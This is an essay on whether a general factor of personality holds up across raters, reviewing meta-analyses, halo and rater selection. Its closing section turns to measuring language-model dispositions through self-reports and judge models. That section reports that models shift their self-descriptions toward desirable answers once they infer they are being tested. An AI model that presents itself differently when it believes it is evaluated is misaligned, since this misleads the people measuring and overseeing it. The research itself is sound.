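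Analysts also correct the averages for unreliability by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. None of Gnambs's studies reported correlations between scores from repeated testing, so he pooled these retest correlations from other research. *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment* pooled 848 of them, with averages ranging from .69 for agreeableness to .76 for extraversion. With reliabilities of .69 and .75, an observed correlation of .10 between agreeableness and emotional stability becomes .14. Same-trait agreement of .40 becomes .58 for agreeableness and .53 for emotional stability. Because the cross-trait and same-trait correlations rise together, *f* is .25 before and after the correction. The correction matters mainly when comparing a pooled correlation with an uncorrected one from a single study.

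Fitting the model also requires a single sample size, but the cells of the matrix have different ones. Gnambs used the harmonic mean, which gives less weight to very large samples than the ordinary mean does. For cells with 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 people, the ordinary mean is 5,000 and the harmonic mean is about 2,200. The choice affects the standard errors of the estimated correlations but not the estimates themselves. Either way, the analyst treats the matrix as if it came from one sample, so the standard errors do not fully reflect how much the studies differ.

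A newer one-stage method deals with this by fitting one model to all the studies' correlations at once. In *Revisiting the big five–academic performance association*, Dang, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied it to 84 studies of university students to estimate how each of the Big Five relates to marks while allowing for the correlations among the traits. Researchers could use the same method to estimate how much the correlation between alpha and beta varies across studies, and to test whether features such as the type of rater explain the variation.

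### Two overlapping pools

The 2012 meta-analysis is *Separating Method Factors and Higher Order Traits of the Big Five*, by Chang, Connelly and Geeza. According to Gnambs, they clearly reproduced alpha and beta but found only weak support for a general factor across informants.

Their list of pooled studies, *Meta-Analysis References Listed as Supplemental Materials*, has nearly 70 entries, the oldest from 1952. It includes unpublished data sets and dissertations, so a preference for striking results is less likely to have shaped the pool. It also includes studies of questionnaires that were not designed to measure the Big Five, such as the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire and a scale of assertive behaviour. An analyst who uses such scales has to assign each to one of the five traits, even if it measures two. Gnambs avoided part of this problem by including only instruments developed within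 the Big Five framework. He also required studies to report how long the raters had known each other.

The two results are not independent, because Gnambs searched the reference list of Chang and colleagues for studies and the pools probably share many samples. The 2012 pool also contains Biesanz and West's data and DeYoung's 2006 sample, so its findings partly repeat those of the single studies. But neither pool is likely to include the Italian pupils who gave the strongest evidence for a general factor, because their study is not on the 2012 list and Gnambs excluded participants under 14.

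### What the raters had in common

Gnambs compared three models of the pooled matrix. The last column gives the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

| Model | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | Comparative fit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five correlated traits, no rater effects | 6,254 | 30 | .597 |
| Five correlated traits, with rater effects | 52 | 10 | .997 |
| Alpha and beta, with rater effects | 238 | 15 | .986 |

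In the first model, one rater's scores on two traits correlate only because the traits themselves do, and the model fits very badly. The second, a correlated-uniqueness model, fits almost perfectly. So a large part of the correlation among one rater's scores does not appear when a second person does the rating. The third model replaces the ten correlations among the traits with alpha and beta. Chi-square rises by 186 for five degrees of freedom, so alpha and beta do not fully account for those correlations, though with thousands of people even small discrepancies produce a rise that large.

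Agreement between raters on the same trait was good, ranging from .43 for neuroticism to .59 for extraversion. The mean absolute correlation among the shared traits was .12. Averaging absolute values counts any negative correlations as positive, so .12 may overstate the support for a general factor. With same-trait agreement of about .50, it corresponds to an average correlation of about .06 between different traits rated by different people. Gnambs reports that most of these individual correlations were below .15 and not significant.

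Alpha consisted mostly of emotional stability, which loaded .70 on it, while agreeableness loaded .30 and conscientiousness .31. Alpha and beta correlated .33, not far below Rushton and Irwing's .45, but the factors themselves were much weaker. If extraversion and openness load about .45 on beta, which roughly reproduces the average correlation of .12, an alpha trait correlates only about .07 with a beta trait, compared with .19 in Rushton and Irwing's model.

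Alpha did not appear in the European samples. Agreeableness correlated only .05 with conscientiousness and .03 with neuroticism there, and the models with higher-order factors did not converge. Beta appeared in both Europe and North America. Gnambs suggests that the structure of personality may differ between cultures, but he warns that some of the European cells contained as few as six studies. Şimşek and colleagues found a clear alpha in German students, and DeYoung and colleagues found one in multi-rater analyses that included a Croatian sample. The missing alpha therefore seems more likely to reflect the small number of European studies than a difference between continents.

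### How large a general factor would be

Gnambs used the Schmid-Leiman procedure to derive a general factor from the alpha-beta correlation of .33. This factor accounted for 16% of the variance in emotional stability and 3% in agreeableness, with the other traits in between. Omega hierarchical was .21.

He describes omega hierarchical as the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain. But under the Schmid-Leiman procedure, that share is the same for every trait and always equals the alpha-beta correlation, so it would be .33. The .21 must have a larger denominator, most likely the full variance of the sum of the five trait scores.

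Gnambs takes from a 1979 paper by Revelle the rule that omega hierarchical should reach at least .50 before anyone interprets the common factor. This is a sensible guide for someone who wants to add up the traits and treat the total as a measure of one thing, since below .50 most of the total reflects something else. It is a poor test of whether a general factor exists, because the result depends on how many traits go into the total. When a general factor loads equally on *k* traits and is the only reason that they correlate, omega hierarchical is

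*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between any two of them. Five traits reach .50 only if they correlate .17 or more. With Gnambs's average of .12 they would reach .41, even if a single factor explained every correlation. Thirty traits that correlated .12 for the same reason would reach .80. Single-rater data can fail the rule as well, as Digman's samples did with .33.

The uneven loadings weaken the case for a general factor more than the missed threshold does. A general factor should improve all five traits, not just make people calmer, but this one accounts for hardly any of the differences in agreeableness.

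### Longer acquaintance, weaker factor

If the general factor is a property of the target, raters who know the target well should see it at least as clearly as raters who do not. Rushton and colleagues used this idea to explain the strong general factor among the Italian pupils. Gnambs tested it first by splitting the samples at about three years of acquaintance. He then repeated the whole meta-analysis 21 times, once for each length of acquaintance from 0 to 20 years, each time giving more weight to samples close to that length.

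| Raters' acquaintance with the target | Alpha-beta correlation | Omega hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | .33 | .21 |
| Up to 3 years (median 6 months) | .57 | .38 |
| More than 3 years (median 14 years) | .24 | .18 |
| Weighted toward 1 year | .54 | .32 |
| Weighted toward 20 years | .11 | .08 |

Raters who had known each other longer agreed more about individual traits, especially openness. Their greater agreement does not explain the fall in the alpha-beta correlation, because the model already corrects for agreement. Correlations between alpha and beta traits weakened relative to those within alpha and within beta.

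The estimate for 20 years is imprecise. Its *p* value of .34 implies a standard error of about .12, so the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −.1 and .3. That range excludes Rushton and Irwing's .45 but not the .33 for the whole pool. The estimate of .24 for the longer-acquainted half is more secure and clearly above zero. So the claim that the general factor weakens has better support than the claim that it disappears, which depends on the 20-year estimate.

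The factor that remained in the longer-acquainted samples was hardly general, however. It explained 28% of the variance in emotional stability but only 0 to 3% in each of the other traits. The 28% is slightly more than an alpha-beta correlation of .24 allows, even if alpha explains all of emotional stability, so the published figures cannot both be exact. They still suggest that alpha had become almost the same as emotional stability. The remaining correlation of .24 would then mean only that calm people are somewhat more outgoing or curious.

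### Whether stereotypes can explain it

Gnambs concludes that the factor raters share is mostly a stereotype. People who barely know a target fill the gaps with a favourable picture of the typical person. They also have beliefs about which traits go together. In research he cites, people who rated photographs judged agreeable faces to be somewhat more open, conscientious, extraverted and emotionally stable. In another study, when one person did all the rating, correlations among the Big Five were about .22 lower for spouses than for strangers.

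But a stereotype that a rater applies equally to everyone cannot correlate with the targets' self-ratings. If Paul gives every new colleague an extra half point on all five traits, their average rises, but their order and every correlation stay the same. If he instead relied on the stereotype more for some colleagues than for others, his ratings of different traits would correlate with each other, but they would still not correlate with the self-ratings unless the colleagues he flatters also flatter themselves.

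The explanation therefore needs a cue that varies between targets, is visible to a near-stranger, and is related to how targets describe themselves. Good looks or a confident manner might work. Paul assumes that a confident colleague is also kind and careful, and the colleague, who is used to being liked, rates herself highly on everything. The cue would not have to be strong. If it loaded .25 on each of Paul's ratings and .25 on each self-rating, it would add .06 to every cross-trait cross-rater correlation, which is about the average for the whole pool.

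The cue could also be a single real trait that is easy to see, such as extraversion, which strangers judge fairly well from a few moments of behaviour. If Paul believes that outgoing people are calm, his ratings of calmness will correlate with his colleagues' self-rated extraversion, even if the colleagues rate themselves with perfect accuracy. The reverse correlation, between Paul's ratings of extraversion and the colleagues' self-rated calmness, would stay at zero. A confident manner would raise both correlations. Gnambs pooled the two correlations separately, but his model estimates a single correlation for the pair. Comparing the two in the short-acquaintance samples would help to show which kind of cue raters use.

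A defender of the general factor could reply that a confident, likeable manner is part of social effectiveness, which is what the factor is supposed to measure. That would explain why near-strangers detect it, but not why people who have known the target for 14 years see less of it in the other four traits.

### What else differs between strangers and spouses

Gnambs compared different samples instead of following the same raters over time, so the trend could reflect something other than acquaintance, most obviously age. The median age was 20.4 in the short-acquaintance samples and 33.5 in the others. Because people's self-rated traits become more distinct as they mature, a general factor might be real at 20 and fade by 35.

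The students in Germany and Turkey help separate the two explanations because they were young but chose close friends and relatives as informants. If youth were the cause, alpha and beta should have correlated strongly in these students too. But their trait correlations imply that alpha and beta correlated at only about .2, close to the value in the long-acquainted samples.

The type of relationship also changes with its length. Spouses and dating partners made up 24% of the raters in Gnambs's pool, relatives 12%, friends or close acquaintances 16%, and strangers or incidental acquaintances another 16%. The rest were peers whose relationship to the target the studies did not specify. Gnambs, citing Connelly and Ones (2010), notes that emotionally attached raters may attribute more desirable qualities to the target. If their favourable view matches the target's own, it should strengthen the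 general factor among spouses and relatives. The factor was weaker among long-acquainted raters, so such attachment would have hidden part of the trend rather than created it.

Friendships may also last longer between people who agree about each other. That would raise same-trait agreement in the long-acquaintance samples, but it doesn't clearly explain why the link between alpha and beta would weaken. Differences in questionnaires are harder to rule out. About 43% of the studies used versions of the NEO inventories and 31% used lists of adjectives. If researchers who studied strangers used adjective lists more often, some of the apparent effect of acquaintance could come from the wording of the questionnaires.

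Gnambs suggests studying roommates paired at random by their university, which would remove the selection of friends and most of the age difference. Researchers have already followed college roommates for four months and found that their ratings of each other came to agree more with self-ratings. A new study would need the full matrix at the start and at the end. If a shared first impression produces the general factor, the correlation between alpha and beta should be lower at the end for the same pairs.

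### Meta-analyses since 2013

Later meta-analyses have mostly used multi-rater data for related questions. In *A Meta‐Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style in Social Desirability*, Connelly and Chang (2016) used such data to separate flattery from real traits in scales meant to detect flattering self-descriptions. Musek's attempt to subtract social desirability from the general factor depends on that distinction.

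*Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* compared average scores in 152 samples with 33,033 people. Self-ratings were generally no more favourable than informants' ratings of the same people, with an average difference of only −.038. This is evidence that people don't generally overrate themselves compared with how others see them, but it isn't evidence against halo as an explanation of the correlations between traits. If half of a group overrate themselves and the other half underrate themselves by the same amount, the average is unbiased, but the self-ratings of different traits still correlate. Informants could also overrate their targets as much as the targets overrate themselves.

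DeYoung and colleagues (2026) come closest to updating the two earlier meta-analyses, because they include meta-analytic data and test the higher-order factors directly. They also control for questions that measure two traits at once, which Gnambs could not do because he had only total trait scores. Such questions may have contributed to his alpha-beta correlation of .33, since DeYoung and colleagues found no consistent correlation between alpha and beta after controlling for them.

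## Shared bias, private knowledge and the choice of raters

Bias shared among raters can make the cross-rater test indicate a general factor that does not exist, and this is the main worry about positive results such as the one from the Italian pupils. The test can also fail to detect a real general factor if raters have private knowledge, meaning that each sees something true that the others miss. That is the main worry about the many results near zero.

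### How raters come to share a bias

The most obvious cause of shared bias is conversation. Marta's husband hears her side of every quarrel at work, so his opinion of her partly reflects her own. Raters who have never met can also share a bias if they all know that she has just won a promotion, or all find her good-looking. The person being rated may even create the bias on purpose. Brian Connelly, a co-author of the 2012 meta-analysis, says in The Varsity's *Do you see yourself the way others see you* (2017) that skilled manipulators could pass an assessment by several raters only if they also masked their behaviour around their peers.

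Most studies let targets choose their informants, and few people would choose someone who dislikes them. This makes the ratings more favourable but does not by itself make different raters' scores correlate. A false general factor appears only if the choice matches informants to the target's self-image, for example if people who think highly of themselves pick admirers and modest people pick blunter friends. If halo loads .5 on every score and the halos of target and informant correlate .2 because of this matching, the matching adds .05 to every cross-trait cross-rater correlation.

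Shared beliefs about which traits go together can have the same effect. *What Personality Scales Measure* counts these beliefs among the systematic influences on personality scores. Suppose any rater who sees Marta as one standard deviation calmer than average also rates her .2 standard deviations kinder. If Paul's and the sister's ratings of calmness correlate .40, his rating of kindness will correlate .08 with her rating of calmness (.2 × .40), even if the traits are unrelated. Choosing raters who have never met does not remove this bias.

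A shared overall impression is unlikely to explain most of the agreement between raters, however. In *Cross-rater agreement on common and specific variance of personality scales and items*, Mõttus, McCrae and colleagues (2014) compared self-ratings and informants' ratings of 2,658 Estonians. Agreement averaged .49 on the Big Five and .56 on what was specific to each of 30 narrower traits. After they controlled for both the broad and the narrower traits, the two raters' answers to single questions still correlated .15 on average. Raters who shared little more than a good or bad opinion of the target could not have agreed so well on details. But a small shared bias is enough to produce a false general factor, and these results don't rule out such a bias. The participants had also picked their own informants, about half of whom were spouses or partners.

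### Agreement with other raters and with the target

One sign of shared bias is that informants agree with one another more than with the target. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) pooled 263 samples with about 44,000 targets and reported both kinds of agreement. The table shows the average of each over the five traits, for single raters and without correction for unreliability.

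| Kind of rater | Agreement with another rater of the same kind | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Family | .36 | .43 |
| Friends | .40 | .35 |
| Housemates and roommates | .26 | .34 |
| Work colleagues | .31 | .20 |
| Incidental acquaintances | .26 | .21 |
| Strangers | .30 | .13 |

Strangers agree with each other more than twice as well as they agree with the target. They have usually watched the same short piece of behaviour, and Connelly and Ones think they probably also rely on common stereotypes. Colleagues show a smaller gap in the same direction, while family members agree better with the target than with each other. Small differences mean little, because the two columns come from partly different studies and each family figure in the first column comes from only two to five samples.

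Time spent together matters less than closeness for agreement with self-ratings. Colleagues see a target for most of the working week, but their ratings agree with self-ratings only slightly better than strangers' do. Parents had known their children for about 18 years, roughly as long as the spouses had known each other, yet parents' ratings correlated .34 with self-ratings and spouses' ratings .45. Connelly and Ones suggest that spouses may be more intimate with the target, and that parents may see their children too favourably or remember them as they used to be. Spouses may also agree with the target because the two have talked for years about what each of them is like, and we cannot tell from agreement alone how much of the .45 comes from that.

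The same meta-analysis provides a partial check on the idea that school marks created the general factor in the Italian pupils. If raters think well of good students in every respect, ratings of every trait should correlate with marks. Other people's ratings of conscientiousness correlated .37 with academic achievement, and their ratings of extraversion .32, but their ratings of agreeableness correlated only .01 (six samples, 1,460 people).

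Marks do seem to have some influence on ratings of extraversion. The correlation between the two was strongest when the rater was a school principal, a referee or an interviewer, and much lower, sometimes negative, when the rater was a friend or classmate. But agreeableness had the second-highest loading on the Italian general factor, and there is no sign in these data that good marks make students seem more agreeable. This weakens the school explanation but does not refute it, because Connelly and Ones excluded targets aged 14 or younger and the Italian pupils were 13 and 14.

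### Why equal averages do not rule out halo

*Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* found that self-ratings were no more favourable on average than informants' ratings. Halo could still be present, because opposite errors can cancel out in an average.

Suppose the true traits are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Half the targets rate themselves half a standard deviation too high on every trait, and the other half rate themselves too low by the same amount. The biases average zero, but they add .25 (.5 × .5) to the variance of each trait and to the covariance of every pair, so self-ratings of different traits correlate .25/1.25, or .20. If each target's friends make the same error as the target, self-ratings and informants' ratings have equal averages, and the cross-rater correlations between different traits are also .20. Equal averages are therefore compatible with private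 halo, shared halo or no halo.

Strangers were the exception in that meta-analysis. They rated targets moderately less favourably than the targets rated themselves, which is hard to reconcile with Gnambs's suggestion that people who barely know a target fill the gaps in their knowledge with a favourable picture of the typical person.

### Traits, reputations and identities

The opposite error arises when a rater's private view is correct. The trait-reputation-identity model, which McAbee and Connelly published in 2016, provides the trait, reputation and identity components that Wiedenroth and colleagues used, plus one for each informant's unique view. Wihler, Blickle and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative approach to more nuanced estimates of personality–job–performance relations*, describe its four factors, which can be written as two equations:

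- Self-rating = *tT* + *iI* + *e*
- Informant's rating = *tT* + *rR* + *uU* + *e*

*T* is the trait as the target and the informants all see it. *I*, the identity, appears only in the self-rating. *R*, the reputation, is what informants share with each other but not with the target, and *U* is one informant's unique view. The small letters are loadings, *e* is error, and the factors are uncorrelated. If Marta interrupts people without noticing, her colleagues' low ratings of her politeness belong to her reputation, while worries she tells nobody about belong to her identity.

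If all raters have equal loadings, two informants' ratings correlate *t*² + *r*², and a self-rating correlates *t*² with an informant's rating. Subtracting the second correlation from the first gives *r*², the share of variance due to reputation. In the table from Connelly and Ones, this share is .17 for strangers (.30 − .13) and .11 for colleagues. The calculation needs at least two informants for each target, because reputation can't be separated from a single informant's unique view.

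The model does not show whether any of these parts is accurate. A reputation may reflect real behaviour that the target overlooks or gossip that everyone has heard, and an identity may reflect self-knowledge or self-flattery.

A general factor could exist in any of the parts. Let *f*ₜ be the correlation between the shared parts of two traits, and *f*ᵣ the correlation between the two reputations. Then a self-rating of one trait and an informant's rating of the other correlate at *t*²*f*ₜ, while ratings of the two traits by two different informants, one trait each, correlate at *t*²*f*ₜ + *r*²*f*ᵣ. If alpha and beta traits correlate more strongly between two informants than between an informant and the target, the target may have a generally good or bad reputation that their self-ratings do not reflect.

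Among the German students, an alpha trait rated by one informant and a beta trait rated by the other had an average correlation of .10. When one of the two ratings was the student's own, the average was .05 or less with either informant. The difference might come from a general reputation among friends, but it is only about one and a half times its standard error, and there was no similar difference among the Turkish students.

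The test would miss a real general factor that lay mainly in the private part of the traits. Suppose half the variance of each trait is visible to others and half is private, and that the visible halves of different traits are unrelated while the private halves correlate .40. The whole traits then correlate .20, but the correlation between one trait as rated by the target and another as rated by a friend is zero. Dividing *h* by *c* does not correct this, because the result is still zero.

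If targets had such private knowledge, we might expect their own ratings of different traits to correlate more strongly than other people's ratings of them do. *Asymmetry in Judgments of Personality* compared the two in 12 samples and found the reverse for traits other than extraversion. Neuroticism and agreeableness, for example, correlated at −.43 in peer ratings and −.29 in self-ratings. This does not support the idea that a general factor is visible mainly to the targets themselves, but it is not decisive, because peers' halo could be hiding the effect of the targets' private knowledge.

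### Whether private views predict behaviour

Recorded behaviour can help show whether a private view is knowledge or bias. Vazire and Mehl (2008), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, asked 80 students how often they did various everyday things compared with the average person, and put the same questions to friends, parents and romantic partners the students had named. The students then carried a small recorder for four days. It switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and they could not tell when. Research assistants listened to about 300 recordings per student and coded what the student was doing.

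Self-ratings and informants' ratings were equally accurate on average, each correlating .26 with the recordings across 20 behaviours. Each also contained information that the other lacked, since adding either one to the other improved Vazire and Mehl's prediction of seven behaviours. Students more accurately rated how much they argued (.28, against −.05 for informants), while informants more accurately rated how often the students attended class (.33, against .07).

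Part of what only one rater sees is therefore accurate, but these results concern single behaviours. Private knowledge of someone's general quality should improve predictions fairly evenly across desirable behaviours, whereas each perspective helped with only some behaviours. Once informants' ratings were included, students' own ratings had a negative weight for attending class (−.17, not significant). The study was not designed to find a general factor, and many of its behaviours, such as watching television or talking on the phone, are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

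Vazire has also proposed that people know themselves best on relatively neutral characteristics. The general factor is far from neutral, so if Vazire is right, it is among the traits on which people are least likely to have accurate self-knowledge that others lack.

Job performance offers a broader test, because someone with a better personality in general should do better at most jobs. In *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, Oh, Wang and Mount (2011) found that observers' ratings of every one of the Big Five predicted overall performance. Adding observers' ratings to self-ratings improved the prediction, but adding self-ratings to observers' ratings did not improve it meaningfully. Connelly and Ones did a similar analysis and found these correlations with performance for a single observer's ratings and for self-ratings:

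| Trait | Observer | Self |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .23 | .12 |
| Openness | .18 | .03 |
| Emotional stability | .14 | .06 |
| Agreeableness | .13 | .06 |
| Extraversion | .08 | .06 |

A general factor could explain why all five traits predict the same outcome, but then the traits with the highest loadings on it should predict best. Openness had by far the lowest loading in Musek's data but is the second-best predictor here. The differences between the traits are small relative to their uncertainty, and loadings vary between samples, so this is only weak evidence against a general factor.

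The observers in these studies were mostly colleagues, who may have known how well the target was doing. Connelly and Ones excluded cases in which the same person rated both personality and performance, but a colleague and a manager could still have heard the same praise. Connelly and Ones also mention a study of 97 people by Hülsheger and Connelly, in which friends' ratings predicted job performance about as well as colleagues' ratings usually do. If larger samples confirm this result, then what colleagues hear at work is not the main reason that observers' ratings predict performance. The result would still not show whether friends see one general quality or several separate ones.

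*A Multirater Perspective on Personality and Performance* applied the trait-reputation-identity model to 422 cadets at a selective military institute in South Korea. The outcomes were grades, task performance and two kinds of helpful behaviour. According to Wihler and colleagues, the reputation factors were related to these outcomes in 13 of 20 cases, and the shared trait factors in only 4. Information that informants have but targets do not report therefore seems to matter for several traits.

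This is the best argument that the cross-rater test misses a real general factor, but it has two gaps. Task performance and helpfulness are usually judged subjectively too, so a cadet's good reputation could raise both the personality ratings and the outcomes. The 13 links could also come from five separate reputations. To support a general factor, an analysis would have to show that what the five reputations have in common predicts the outcomes better than the reputation for a single trait, such as conscientiousness.

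Wihler and colleagues' own study has the same limits. They collected 571 sets of ratings, each from an employee and two coworkers, and found that every Big Five trait predicted a matching aspect of performance. But in each set the same three people rated both personality and performance, and each of the five samples covered only one trait, so the study could not test whether the traits correlate with one another.

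In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson come closer to a general evaluation. They used an extended version of the model to separate shared moral character, moral identity and moral reputation in two samples totaling 458 people. The same approach would work for a score covering all five traits, though moral character is more about being kind and dependable than being outgoing or curious.

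### Substance and style in social desirability scales

Social desirability scales were an earlier attempt to separate private bias from private knowledge without a second rater. They ask about unlikely virtues, such as never having told a lie. A high score is meant to identify people who describe themselves too favourably ("style"), but a high scorer may instead be unusually virtuous ("substance"). In *Social desirability scales: More substance than style*, McCrae and Costa (1983) compared the self-reports of 215 adults with ratings by their spouses and reached the conclusion given in the title.

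Connelly and Chang tested this on a much larger scale by combining personality ratings from several raters, scores on social desirability scales, and measures of performance in one meta-analytic matrix. This let them separate the traits that different raters agree on from a self-report factor, which is what a person's self-ratings have in common beyond those traits. The self-report factor had some influence on social desirability scores, but conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness had more.

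Those are the three alpha traits, so subtracting a social desirability score from self-ratings removes some real alpha along with the bias. This may be why emotional stability's loading fell and extraversion's rose when Musek tried it. His general factor remained after the subtraction, but this is weak evidence against bias as its source, because the scale measures only part of the bias it is meant to remove.

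Perinelli (2026) has since found that people's rank order in social desirability stays roughly the same over time, and that their scores are consistently associated with the Big Five. Perinelli takes this as evidence that social desirability is like a trait. It could equally be a stable habit of self-flattery, which would also last for years and bias all five self-ratings.

Connelly and Chang found a slight negative relationship between the self-report factor and performance. If people who rated themselves higher than others rated them had real social effectiveness that others had failed to notice, they should have performed better. Of all the evidence here, this result bears most directly on the general part of self-ratings, and it suggests that this part is mostly bias, at least where performance is concerned. The conclusion may not extend to inner life, since Connelly and Ones cite two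 studies in which self-ratings predicted daily records of emotion better than other people's ratings did.

### Who should choose the raters, and from where

The researcher, not the target, should make the final choice of informants. Michael Mount similarly notes that job applicants will not name a referee who would speak badly of them (University of Iowa, 2013). One solution is to ask each target for ten names and draw from the list at random. This still leaves out the target's enemies, but it stops targets from choosing only friends who see them as they see themselves.

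Roommates assigned by a university avoid the problem more completely. In the data from Connelly and Ones, roommates' ratings correlated .39 with self-ratings, slightly higher than friends' ratings did, while the correlation for people who only lived in the same dormitory or house was .22. Many of those roommates may have chosen to live together. But in a study that Connelly and Ones describe, ratings by roommates who started out as strangers also agreed with self-ratings about as well as friends' ratings did, whether or not the roommates got on well.

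Informants should come from at least two settings, such as work and family, with two from each. We can then compare pairs from the same setting with pairs from different settings. Suppose an alpha and a beta trait correlate .12 between two colleagues and .03 between a colleague and a relative. Most of the .12 is then specific to work, so it does not reflect a general factor. It could come from office gossip, or some people could really be both kinder and more inventive at work than at home.

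### How many raters

The right number of raters depends on the purpose. More raters are better for measuring one person's standing on a trait. Connelly and Ones calculate that averaging five raters gives a reliability of .80 if single raters agree at .45, and that ten are needed if they agree at .30. But a reliable average can still contain a shared bias, because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between raters.

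Even without shared bias, averaging is a poor way to test for a general factor. With *n* raters, the correlation between the averages for two traits is

(*w* + (*n* − 1)*h*) / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*).

If the traits are unrelated, with *w* = .30 and *c* = .40, two traits averaged over five raters correlate .12, and over ten raters .07, because each rater's halo still contributes to both averages. The cross-rater correlations are zero without any averaging, so it is better to keep the raters separate.

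For estimating those correlations, a few raters per target are enough. With *N* targets and unrelated traits, the sampling variance of the average correlation between trait 1 from one rater and trait 2 from another is approximately

[1 + 2(*n* − 2)*c* + (*n*² − 3*n* + 3)*c*² + *w*²] / [*n*(*n* − 1)*N*].

With the same values of *w* and *c*, three raters per target give the most precise estimate for a fixed number of completed questionnaires. Two or four raters need only 5 to 7% more questionnaires for the same precision, but ten need about 80% more, because each extra rater describes someone already rated instead of a new person. Two informants from each of two settings are therefore nearly as efficient as three raters, and they also allow the comparison between settings.

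### Patterns that would reveal each error

Researchers should ask informants whether they know each other, whether they have discussed the target, and what they know about the target's marks, income or position. They also need records of behaviour that do not depend on anyone's opinion and that cover all five traits. The table shows what different results would suggest. In the table, "correlation" means the average correlation between alpha and beta traits from different raters.

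| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The correlation is high for raters who talk to each other and near zero for raters who have never met | Shared opinion |
| It is higher for informants chosen by the target than for assigned ones who know the target equally well | Informants matched to the target's self-image |
| It falls sharply when marks, looks or status are held constant | A shared cue, unless the general factor itself improves marks or status |
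| It is positive within each setting and near zero between settings, and recorded behaviour follows the same pattern | Real differences in how people behave in each setting |
| It is near zero everywhere, but one rater's overall impression predicts recorded behaviour for all five traits | A real general factor that the test missed |

To test whether private knowledge has hidden a general factor, a researcher could remove what other raters also see from one rater's five scores, then correlate what the scores still have in common with behaviours such as arriving on time, helping a stranger, staying calm in a dispute, starting conversations and choosing unfamiliar books. If this shared part is halo, it should predict none of these behaviours. If it reflects knowledge of one or two traits, it should predict only the behaviours that belong to those traits. If it predicts all of them, that would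 be the strongest evidence of a hidden general factor.

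## What could serve as separate raters of a language model

The same ambiguity arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and researchers want to know a model's dispositions, its stable tendencies to behave in certain ways across situations, such as honesty or flattery of users. If one questionnaire gives a model high scores for honesty, kindness and carefulness, the model may have all three traits, or the rater may be biased in its favor.

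How generosity creates a false correlation depends on who does the scoring. When 25 models each describe themselves, every target has its own rater, as in most of the human studies. The models that describe themselves most flatteringly then score highest on everything. A judge model (a language model that scores another model's outputs) usually rates all 25. Equal leniency towards all of them doesn't change the correlations, so the judge creates a false correlation only if it favours some models over others, such as those that write long answers or come from its own developer.

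A second method helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. The five main candidates are the model's answers about itself, ratings by judge models, ratings by people, scored behaviour in tasks, and measurements of the model's internal activations.

### The model's answers about itself

A self-report questionnaire measures the text a model produces when asked to describe its own behaviour. The answers are far from random. Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, reviews a study in which Serapio-García and colleagues gave Big Five questionnaires to 18 models and, for the largest instruction-tuned models, found correlations of about .80 to .90 with established benchmarks. But two questionnaires completed by the same model come from one rater, however well they agree.

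The best-known bias is toward socially desirable answers. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues found that models' answers moved toward the desirable end of each trait, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as they answered more questions and could infer that they were being tested. The shift was larger in more capable models, so it could produce a false general factor. If half the models shifted by 1.2 standard deviations on every trait and the other half did not shift, unrelated traits would correlate .26 in the self-reports, slightly more than the average correlation in Musek's human data.

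Training can also make a self-description more uniform. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models before and after instruction training, using a Big Five questionnaire and one about self-regulation (self-control in pursuit of goals). Before training, only conscientiousness and agreeableness reliably predicted self-regulation. Afterwards, all five traits did, each in the desirable direction. Someone who saw only the questionnaire results might conclude that training had given the models a general factor of personality.

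Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried to remove the bias by changing the format. They gave nine models 50 invented personas and told them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. The second instruction shifted the scores a great deal on ordinary rating scales, but much less when the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements about different traits.

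This format is less useful for testing for a general factor. If a model is better than average on every trait by the same amount, both statements describe it equally well, so its answers may look like those of an average model. Okada and colleagues also drew their personas from human Big Five correlations, so any general factor among the personas would come from the study's design.

Self-reports do not always suggest a general factor. Contreras wrote 300 questions about behaviour specific to language models and asked 25 models from 17 developers each question 30 times. The answers grouped into five dispositions: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (leaving judgements to the user), guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Models that described themselves as more responsive also described themselves as less bold (−.63). Contreras worded the questions so that neither answer would look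 better, which may be why the dispositions shared no flattering element.

The question format also affects how models rank on self-report. Contreras asked about the same 12 tendencies with rating scales and with multiple-choice scenarios, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (an average correlation of −.07). Anyone who uses self-report as one rater therefore has to choose which format to use.

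### Judge models

A judge model scores another model's replies. The scores measure how the replies look to a particular kind of reader, and running the judge costs little enough that it can score thousands of replies.

The most direct evidence of halo comes from essay marking. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, scoring separate qualities where the marking scheme allowed it. With each essay's overall quality and each model's severity statistically removed, a model's scores for different qualities still correlated .26 on average (range .15 to .49). One of two trained human markers using the same scheme showed at least as much halo as any of the models. Requesting the score for each quality separately halved the models' halo.

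Scoring each criterion in a separate request is now a common precaution. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, has its judges score one criterion at a time, and cites Thorndike's work on halo among its reasons. But this can only stop one score from influencing the next. If polished prose makes a reply seem both more honest and kinder, it will still do so when honesty and kindness are scored in separate requests.

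*JudgeProfile* (2026) hints that a judge model's overall preference affects its judgements of single qualities. Pairs of judges agreed 79% of the time about which of two answers was more internally consistent when they preferred the same answer, but only 60% of the time when they preferred different ones. For verbosity, which is easier to count and less clearly good or bad, the figures were 94% and 93%. Halo would produce this pattern, but so would judges who disagree about consistency and base their overall preference on it.

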